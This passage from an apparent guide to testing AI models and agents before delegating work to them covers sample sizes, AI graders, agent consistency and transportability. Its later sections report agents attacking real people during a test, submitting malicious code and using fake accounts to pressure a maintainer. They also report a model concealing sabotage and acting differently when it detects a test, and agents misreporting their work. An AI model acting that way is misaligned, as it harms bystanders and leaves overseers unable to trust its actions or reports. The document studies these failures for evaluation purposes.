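| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90,000 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many letters. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would use up three months' savings from delegating the forms.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a model whose true error rate is only slightly below the target will probably make an error during the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of no errors in 300 letters is only 22%. One error raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

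Severe errors are the hardest to rule out. If the model missorts 2% of forms, and one missorted form in a hundred leads to something like an eviction, then this happens to one form in 5,000. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the office would need 15,000 forms without a severe error, more than nine months' worth. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the office should expect three severe errors in that time.

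*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often rare failures occur. The method scans many outputs without human labels, then labels small, targeted batches. Its estimates tracked direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000, whereas labeling the same number of random outputs usually found no failures. The estimates were still inaccurate at the lowest failure rates when the scan did not cover the failures well. One experiment also relied on versions of the model saved earlier and later in training, which a commercial supplier's customer would not normally have.

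Even if the error rate is low, the model may also make kinds of errors that the sample doesn't contain. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case shows a new kind of error is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If eight kinds of error each occurred once among the 400 letters, the estimated chance that the next letter shows a new kind is 8/400, or 2%.

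*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. The office could grade letters one at a time and stop as soon as the bound is low enough, without the penalty that the impatient manager incurred. On records of real coding sessions, the bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checks. The basic version requires test cases drawn at random from the mix that the system will handle in use, though an extension allows for a different mix.

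### Choosing how many letters of each kind to grade

A random sample of 400 letters contains about 160 forms because forms make up 40% of the traffic. The office could instead choose how many letters of each kind to grade and draw them at random within each kind, which is called *stratified sampling*. It then has to weight each kind's error rate by that kind's share of the traffic. If it grades 300 forms and 100 free-text letters and finds error rates of 2% and 12%, it has found 18 errors in 400 letters, or 4.5%. The correct estimate for all traffic is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%.

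The best numbers depend on the question. *Neyman allocation* gives the most precise overall rate by grading more cases in groups that are large or have more variable outcomes. The formula, where *N*ₕ is the size of group *h* and *S*ₕ the standard deviation of its outcomes, is:

number graded in group *h* ∝ *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts this to tests of language models. With this method, the office would grade about 89 forms and 311 free-text letters instead of 160 and 240, which would lower the variance of the overall estimate by about 12%. But the office already knows what to do with free-text letters and needs evidence about forms. Two errors in 89 forms would give an upper bound of about 7%, too high to justify delegation. The office would do better to make forms a larger share of the sample than they are of the traffic.

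Nobody knows *S*ₕ before grading, so researchers estimate it from a model's confidence scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach on 19 question-answering systems for which people had already graded every answer. Compared with sampling in proportion to group size, the mean squared error of the estimate fell by as much as 49.5% for one system and rose by 71.7% for another. For the second system, an automatic scorer was nearly certain about a group of answers, so the method graded only five of them instead of 25. The scorer was overconfident, as people judged only 77% of the answers in that group to be supported by their evidence.

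*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes an even more selective approach, where people grade only the cases in which the model is least confident. This finds errors quickly, but the sample's uncorrected error rate will usually overstate the model's overall rate, and the sample will miss confident mistakes. *Active testing* also chooses informative cases, but it corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this gives accurate estimates with a manageable amount of computing. But adaptive designs need careful analysis. When Liu and colleagues used early grades to decide where to collect the rest and then pooled them all, their ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The office should set its sample sizes in advance unless it has a statistician.

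### How many cases it takes to test a confidence score

The 400 letters can show whether to delegate forms. Testing whether a confidence score is accurate enough to pick out individual letters usually takes many more. Clinical researchers, who face the same problem when they test predicted risks, choose a sample size by deciding how precisely they need to know each measure of performance. In the office, the event being predicted is a wrong answer, and its predicted risk is 1 minus the confidence score.

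The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the number of errors observed by the number the scores predict. If the scores on the 400 letters average 0.95, they predict 20 errors, so the 32 observed errors give a ratio of 32/20 = 1.6. The 95% interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.23, so the office knows the scores are overconfident but not by how much.

The *calibration slope* comes from fitting a line to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

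log-odds of an actual error = γ + *S* × log-odds of an error according to the score

Here *S* is the slope, and perfect scores have *S* = 1 and γ = 0. If *S* is 0.5 and γ is 0, a letter with a stated 1% chance of error has a 9% chance. The office would then accept a letter under its 5% rule that it should check.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many patients a new test of a covid-19 model would need. The model predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, and about 43% do. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) does the same calculation for a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, which 22% of the patients had.

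| Measure | What it tells the office about a confidence score | Patients needed, covid-19 model | Patients needed, thrombosis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Whether the scores predict the right total number of errors | 423 | 1,379 |
| Calibration slope | Whether the scores are too extreme | 949 | 2,430 |
| c-statistic | Whether wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones | 347 | 385 |
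| Net benefit | Whether using the score to choose which letters to check is worthwhile | 38 or 407, depending on the threshold | – |

The largest number in each column is the required sample size, since the sample has to be big enough for every measure. The thrombosis study needs more patients partly because Snell and colleagues wanted a 95% interval for the slope only 0.2 wide, such as 0.9 to 1.1, while Riley and colleagues accepted a width of 0.3. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 for the covid-19 model would raise its requirement from 949 patients to 2,137.

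Many researchers have instead followed a fixed rule of at least 100 events, or 200 for a calibration curve. Collins and colleagues proposed at least 100, and ideally 200 or more, after seeing studies with far fewer. One study tested a model on 155 patients, only eight of whom died, and reported a c-statistic of 0.95. Another had a single event and reported a perfect c-statistic of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

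The rule prevents such absurdities but does not guarantee a useful result. In the thrombosis example, with 100 events, the interval is 0.09 wide for the c-statistic but 0.46 wide for the slope. Even with 200 events, the slope's interval is 0.33 wide. Its width also depends on how much the predictions differ from one another. In simulations where every patient had a similar predicted risk, Snell and colleagues found intervals for the slope more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. The slope would also be hard to estimate for a language model that gives almost every answer a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95.

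Riley and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated model whose predictions are perfectly calibrated. They drew 100 samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events in each, and plotted a calibration curve for each sample. Where the model predicted a risk of 90%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. A researcher with only one of those samples could easily have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

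The office can run a similar simulation before grading anything. Snell and colleagues start with a guess at how the predictions will be distributed. They generate imaginary outcomes that match the predictions, calculate each measure and its interval, and repeat this several hundred times. If the average interval is too wide, they increase the sample size and start again. The office could base its initial guess on the model's predictions for ungraded letters.

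For the observed-to-expected ratio, a formula is enough. If φ is the error rate and *s* is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, the number of letters needed is about:

*n* = (1 − φ)/(φ*s*²)

With an 8% error rate, estimating that rate to within about 10% of its value takes 4,400 letters, more than the office receives in a month. Finding 100 errors would take 1,250 letters.

### Using a second model as a grader

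A language model can grade thousands of letters cheaply, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose the office asks a second model whether the first one sorted each letter correctly. It finds errors in 6% of all 4,000 letters. In the 400 letters that people have also graded, its verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

| | People say wrong | People say right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader model says wrong | 18 | 4 | 22 |
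| Grader model says right | 14 | 364 | 378 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The grader therefore finds 5.5% errors where people find 8%, which is 2.5 points too few. *Prediction-powered inference* adds that difference to the grader's result for all the letters:

corrected error rate = 6% + (8% − 5.5%) = 8.5%

The correction is unbiased if the 400 letters are a random sample of the 4,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance. If *p* is the grader's error rate on *N* letters, *d* the share of the *m* hand-graded letters on which people and grader disagree, and *b* the difference between their two rates, then:

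variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m*

Here *d* is 18/400 = 4.5%, and the 95% interval is roughly 6.3% to 10.7%. (The formula assumes that the two sets of letters don't overlap, which makes little difference here.) That is somewhat narrower than the interval from human grades alone, and about as narrow as 590 human-graded letters would give. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 letters that people graded, so having the grader read another 4,000 would hardly help.

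A grader that often disagrees with people can make the estimate worse than human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

corrected rate = rate found by people + λ × (grader's rate on all letters − grader's rate on the hand-graded letters)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. The best weight for the office is about 0.75, which gives 8.4%.

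The office could get nearly the same benefit by running the grader first and then sampling proportionally from the letters it marks right and wrong. With the proportions in the table, people would find errors in 18 of 22 letters marked wrong and 14 of 378 marked right. Weighting these error rates by 6% and 94% also gives 8.4%. Liu and colleagues found that after they divided answers into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with the simpler method.

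How well a model's grades agree with people's depends heavily on the grading task. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people graded 400 short answers without seeing a language model's grades. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.95 with each other, and 0.97 and 0.93 with the model. But both the people and the model had a reference answer. At T-Tech, a model that compared pairs of answers without one reached an agreement of only 0.62. Reference answers for some tasks and checklists for others raised this to 0.85. The office's grader has no reference answer for the 3,600 letters that nobody has graded, so 0.62 may be a better guide.

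Another common correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, uses the grader's sensitivity, the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity, the share of correct answers it passes:

corrected rate = (grader's rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the office, sensitivity is 18/32 = 56% and specificity is 364/368 = 99%, giving a corrected rate of 8.9%. The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 0.55. It would be 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guessed. When J is near 0, small errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity produce large errors in the corrected rate.

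A manager can use the same two figures to adjust a threshold. According to a formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), this grader would report a true error rate of 5% as 1.1% + (56% − 1.1%) × 5%, or about 3.8%. Accepting any group of letters with a grader-reported rate below 5% would therefore be too lenient. The 3.8% figure is only a starting point, because the office estimated the grader's sensitivity from 32 errors, and the grader may be better or worse on forms than on free-text letters.

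When the supplier offers a new model, the correction measured on the old model's answers may not fit the new one's. The office would need people to grade a fresh sample of the new model's answers before it could trust a comparison between the two. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Applying one correction to both models could give a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

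## Testing agents that act over many steps

Sorting a letter takes a single decision. Suppose the benefits office also wants an *agent*, a language model that works through a task by using software tools, to handle changes of address. The agent would read the letter, find the claimant's record, check the claimant's identity, edit the address and send a confirmation. Even if each step goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only about 90% of the time.

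A success rate of 90% can describe very different agents. Agent A always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing any task. If the office ran each task once, it probably couldn't tell them apart, but five runs of each task would separate them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks that succeed in all five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
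| Tasks that succeed at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |

A supplier who quoted only pass@5 would make Agent B look almost perfect.

If the office runs each task once in real use, both agents make the same number of errors, but the office can reduce those errors in different ways. It can find out which tasks Agent A fails, perhaps letters from couples who share a claim, and hand those to a clerk. Agent B's failures follow no pattern, so the office could instead have it plan each change five times and use the plan that most runs agree on. That plan would be wrong less than 1% of the time if the runs fail independently. This method works for plans but not for actions such as sending a confirmation, because the claimant would receive all five.

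Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with *outcome consistency*, where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed:

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ(2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A therefore scores 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × (−1)² = 1, and Agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

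The score of 0.64 requires enough runs to know each task's true success rate. With only five runs, Agent B would score about 0.71 on average, because five runs often have the same outcome by luck. With one run, every agent scores 1, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. An early version of the paper misstated the calculation, so it's best to avoid older copies.

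### Twelve measures and fifteen models

Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures that Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of the same task |
| | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
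| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and number of tool calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
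| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures (AUROC) |
| | Brier score | Squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the worst breach is, in tasks that have one |

They applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The models also attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that contain no errors. In these tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

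Each agent ran every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the supplier's servers. GPT-4o reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The researchers also injected faults into 20% of tool calls and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

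Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where agents use the open web and more can go wrong. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar actions across repeated runs, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can find more routes to a solution.

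Rewording still caused pronounced drops in accuracy for several models on GAIA, although it had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench. Nearly all the models handled faults and format changes well, but the fault test seems to have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls (20% × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent as failures.

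Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the answers the agent was most confident about was no better than keeping answers at random, so a user could not have relied on those models' confidence ratings to decide which tasks to check.

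The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of their breaches were minor or moderate. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. Severe breaches became rare but still occurred.

These results do not cover models released after May 2026. In late November 2026, the findings on the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, still covered the same 24 months of development.

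### Would a more accurate agent be reliable anyway?

High accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency, so the measure is less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. By their own formula, an agent with an average success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. This partly supports the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. At a 90% success rate, two agents can still differ as much as A and B do.

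Another objection is that consistency can be undesirable, since a brainstorming tool that always gives the same ideas is not much use. The paper accepts this and suggests that users drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit them. The benefits office, for example, probably doesn't care about the order of an agent's actions, as long as the agent checks identity before making the edit.

The study's main limits are that it covers a narrow range of tasks and uses only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark. A different scaffold could change the results. A language model judged the safety breaches, and it makes mistakes. Turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, each counts for almost 4 points of accuracy, so small differences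 between models on that benchmark mean little.

### A test plan for the office

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Its definition of failure includes reaching a correct result in an unacceptable way, such as through an unauthorised action or a privacy breach. The paper counts it as a success when an agent stops and asks a person because it lacks information.

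The office should therefore list its rules before testing. The agent must check identity before editing a record, change only what the letter asks for, and never reveal one claimant's details to another. The office can then run the agent on a copy of the records system with outgoing post turned off. It must grade the agent's actions as well as the final record, because an agent that skips the identity check will still produce the right record whenever the letter is genuine.

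How many times should the agent run each task? For *T* tasks with *K* runs each, the variance of the measured success rate is:

variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*T*

*V* is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. For Agent A, *V* is 0.09 and *W* is 0. For Agent B, it is the other way round. This is what the office would get from three possible tests:

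| Test | Standard error, Agent A | Standard error, Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

For estimating the average, new tasks are always at least as good as repeats. Repeats help the office find out which kind of agent it has. If it runs 100 tasks five times each, Agent A will fail about 10 of them all five times, while Agent B will fail about 41 at least once but almost none all five times. A sensible plan is to run 100 tasks five times each and then several hundred others once.

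Five successes in a row do not show that a task is safe to delegate, because an agent that fails the task 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of achieving them. Showing that the failure rate on one task is below 5% takes 59 successes and no failures, so the office should save long series of runs for the few tasks where an error would do most harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source tool, optstop, that helps by continuing tests where uncertainty is high and stopping them where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

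The office should choose perturbations it expects to encounter. For example, its records system will sometimes time out, and a software update may rename a field. If clerks will type instructions to the agent in their own words, the test should include several wordings of each instruction. If the instruction is fixed, only the letters vary, and a random sample of real letters already includes that variation.

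A drop in accuracy under these conditions also has to be larger than the ordinary difference between runs. With Agent B and 100 tasks, two identical runs would often differ by 4 points or more. The robustness scores that Rabanser and colleagues use can exaggerate small losses, because they cap the ratio at 1, which removes gains due to luck but not losses.

### Why an average hides severe errors

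Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall score, but the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of those breaches)

The judge rates each breach from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 count as low severity, with a weight of 0.25. Ratings up to 8 count as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and anything higher has a weight of 1. If a task has several breaches, only the worst one counts.

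The safety score counts a high-severity breach only four times as much as a low-severity one. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 20 tasks out of 100, perhaps by leaving out a postcode, therefore gets the same score, 0.95, as an agent that commits a high-severity breach in five tasks out of 100, perhaps by deleting a claimant's record. In the office's earlier example of sorting errors, the rare disaster cost about 500 times as much as an ordinary error (5,010 against 10). The severity scale also suits some organisations badly. The judge is instructed to rate the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, which is medium, but a benefits office might consider it among the worst things an agent could do.

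The office should therefore define its own severity levels, report the number of breaches at each level, and read the full record of every severe breach. A single severe breach in testing is a reason to restrict what the agent can do, for example by removing its permission to delete records, even if its average score is high. A few hundred tasks without a severe breach are only weak evidence that the agent is safe, because ruling out rare disasters takes thousands of tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow changes.

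### When a model takes real life for a test

An agent that recognises a test may follow rules it would break in real use. An agent may also mistake real use for a test and treat real people as part of a simulation.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when AISI researchers were testing how well several models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The researchers had deliberately left internet access on and turned some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer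 to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

A short test can easily miss such behaviour. If an agent takes unsanctioned action in nine out of 43 runs, a single run has a 79% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 31% chance. If the worst behaviour occurs in only one out of 43 runs, five runs have an 89% chance of missing it.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have attacked because it had concluded they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet.

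With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might work better. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Only three of them showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

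This is a reason not to rely on interviews when deciding what to delegate. An office could ask its agent whether it may edit a record without checking identity, and the agent could answer correctly but still edit one without checking halfway through a long task.

The newest model in that comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

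Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has said that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 has also said that real people were part of a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested.

The best remedy is to make the test resemble real work. When Williams and colleagues replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations to predict a new model's behaviour before release, GPT-5.2 classified few of them as tests. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because each action changes what the agent sees next. If the agent opens a different record from the one a clerk opened last month, the log of the clerk's work does not contain the reply the agent needs. AISI had a program invent realistic replies. The office could do better by restoring a backup of its records system from the day each letter arrived,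 so that the agent gets real replies from the same tools it will use later.

### Tasks that succeed in the wrong way

Agents can also complete a task in a way that the user did not want. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints of this kind from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They left out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories in seven groups:

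| Group | Share of reported failures | What it might look like at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent spends all night retrying a locked record |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It edits the address before the identity check it was told to do first |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports sending a confirmation that it never sent |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It also "corrects" the claimant's phone number |
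| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It agrees with a clerk who has misread the letter |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It sends the new address to a former partner |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It closes the case without changing the address |

A test that checks only whether the final address is correct would miss most of these examples. Misrepresentation is a particular problem for testers who rely on the agent's account of its own work. AISI gave models a record of earlier work that included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier models. The office should check the post log for the confirmation instead of reading the agent's report.

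The shares in the table do not show how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of these communities focus on coding or on running models at home. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Only 36 could describe a specific delegation failure unprompted, but many more recognised failures after reading a short scenario. Of the 17 people asked about agents giving in to a user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, compared with only 1 of the 14 asked about an exposure of information. Across the 23 categories, the share of people who had experienced a failure had almost no correlation with the number of complaints about it on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would mean the same ranking). The office can use the list to decide which failures to look for, but it has to measure how often they happen itself.

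Participants expected the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice, which is another reason to look for failures before delegation starts. People who had already experienced a failure thought it easier to spot than people who had not. These are opinions about scenarios rather than measurements of what anyone detected, but they suggest the simple precaution of showing the clerks who will oversee the agent some records of test runs in which it went wrong.

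## Estimating reliability when local answers cannot be graded

A local test needs someone to mark the model's answers right or wrong, and sometimes nobody can. A lender does not learn which borrowers will default until months after approving their loans, and a hospital may need a specialist examination to confirm each diagnosis. Suppose the benefits office has no experienced clerks to spare for grading the model's answers on its own letters. It can still count what arrives, which is 40% forms and 60% free-text letters. The supplier has also shared the graded results for the 1,000 letters, all sent elsewhere, that produced its published accuracy of 96%.

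Forms made up 80% of those letters. The 4% error rate is below the office's 5% threshold, so a manager might delegate everything. Whether that rate is relevant to the office depends on *transportability*, the conditions under which a user can adjust a result from one population and apply it to another.

### Two conditions for carrying a result over

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, work out these conditions for clinical prediction models. They assume that researchers know the features and outcomes of patients in one population, the source, but only the features of patients in another, the target. Statisticians call such features *covariates*. For a letter, they might be its type, length and language. Researchers can estimate the model's performance in the target population if two conditions hold:

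- **Same outcomes:** cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations.
- **Overlap:** every kind of case in the target population can also occur in the source.

If the same-outcomes condition holds and only the mix of cases differs, the change is a *covariate shift*. Overlap requires the supplier's tests to cover the kinds of case the office gives the model, but the tests can include other kinds too. If the supplier also tested the model on solicitors' letters, which the office never gives it, the office can ignore those results.

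A different mix of cases matters only if the model does better on some kinds of case than on others. If the model's error varies with a feature, Steingrimsson and colleagues call that feature a *prediction error modifier*. The type of letter is a modifier, because the model missorts 2% of forms but 12% of free-text letters, while the postcode probably is not. Whether a feature is a modifier depends on the model. For example, handwriting would not be one for a model that read handwriting and typed text equally well.

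### Reweighting the supplier's test

The adjustment follows from the two conditions. The office's error rate is an average over every kind of letter, *x*:

office's error rate = Σ (office's share of *x*) × (office's error rate on *x*)

The office does not know its own error rate on each kind, but the same-outcomes condition allows it to use the supplier's:

office's error rate = Σ (office's share of *x*) × (supplier's error rate on *x*)

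Overlap means that the supplier's share of *x* is never zero, so the office can multiply and divide by it:

office's error rate = Σ (supplier's share of *x*) × *w*(*x*) × (supplier's error rate on *x*)

*w*(*x*) = (office's share of *x*) / (supplier's share of *x*)

The result is an average over the supplier's letters in which each letter counts *w*(*x*) times:

| | Letters tested | Errors | Supplier's share | Office's share | Weight | Weighted errors |
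|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 800 | 16 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 8 |
| Free-text letters | 200 | 24 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 72 |
| All letters | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 100% | – | 80 |

The office's estimated error rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. Delegating everything looked worthwhile at 4%, but at 8% it would cost more than checking everything. If the manager can delegate forms alone, the separate error rates of 2% and 12% are enough to decide, without weights.

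Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now depends on 200 letters. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / 2,000 = 500

Even 500 is too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally for all letters, but here the letters with the largest weights are also the ones the model most often gets wrong. The 95% interval runs from about 5.3% to 10.7%, which is what about 380 random letters from the office would give, and still lies above the threshold.

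With only two kinds of letter, the office can find the weights by counting. With dozens of features, most combinations occur once or never, so Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend *inverse-odds weighting*. The office pools its letters with the supplier's and trains a simple model to estimate the probability *p* that a letter with given features came from the supplier. The weight is proportional to (1 − *p*)/*p*, the odds that the letter came from the office. Suppose the office pools 4,000 of its own letters with the supplier's 1,000. If 1,600 of the forms are from the office and 800 from the supplier, the odds for a form are 2. If 2,400 of the free-text letters are from the office and 200 from the supplier, the odds for a free-text letter are 12. Dividing by 4, because the office contributed four times as many letters, gives weights of 0.5 and 3 again.

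The weights describe the letters, so the same calculation works for a good model, a bad one or one with a systematic flaw. The relationship between a letter's features and its right destination has to be the same in both places, but nobody has to know what it is. The office also has to use the same model version and prompt as the supplier.

Steingrimsson and colleagues add that equal average outcomes are not enough. Suppose a model predicts a five-day hospital stay for a certain kind of patient. All such patients stay five days at one hospital, but at another, half stay two days and half stay eight. The average is the same, but the model is always right at the first hospital and always off by three days at the second. This problem cannot arise when the outcome is whether the model was right or wrong, because the average is then the error rate.

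### When a condition fails

Suppose the office sends housing appeals to a separate team. The supplier's test did not include this rule, and the rule raises the model's error rate on free-text letters to 15%. The true overall rate is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.8%, but the weighted estimate is still 8%.

Collecting more ungraded letters would not reveal the difference. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, without some assumption linking the two populations, more ungraded cases can improve an estimate of the new mix but cannot show how the right answers arise. This is also why some formal guarantees about a model's accepted answers fail under shift. Even 240 graded letters might not be enough. The office's earlier test of that many free-text letters gave a 95% interval of 8.5% to 16.8%, which includes both 12% and 15%.

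If overlap fails, the office can still identify which kinds of letters the supplier's tests left out. Suppose a tenth of its letters are in a language that the supplier never tested, and the other nine-tenths have an error rate of 8%. The tested nine-tenths contribute 7.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. The untested tenth could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the office can conclude only that the overall rate is between 7.2% and 17.2%.

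These bounds are wide, but they still rule out delegating everything. Their width would matter more for forms. If a tenth of the forms were in the new language, the error rate on forms would be between 1.8% and 11.8%, and the office could not tell whether it was above or below 5%. The simplest remedy is not to delegate any letters in that language, which leaves only forms that the supplier's evidence covers.

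A few test cases in the new language would satisfy the overlap condition but wouldn't help much. If the supplier had tested five letters in that language, each would have a weight of 10%/0.5% = 20, and a single error among them would raise the overall estimated error rate by two percentage points.

### Which differences weighting can remove

Before calculating any weights, the office should decide which differences the weights can correct. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list "threats" to applying a result elsewhere without stating what would justify doing so. They suggest this is partly because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". They offer a way to find "licenses to transport", which are assumptions that, if true, would justify applying a result elsewhere.

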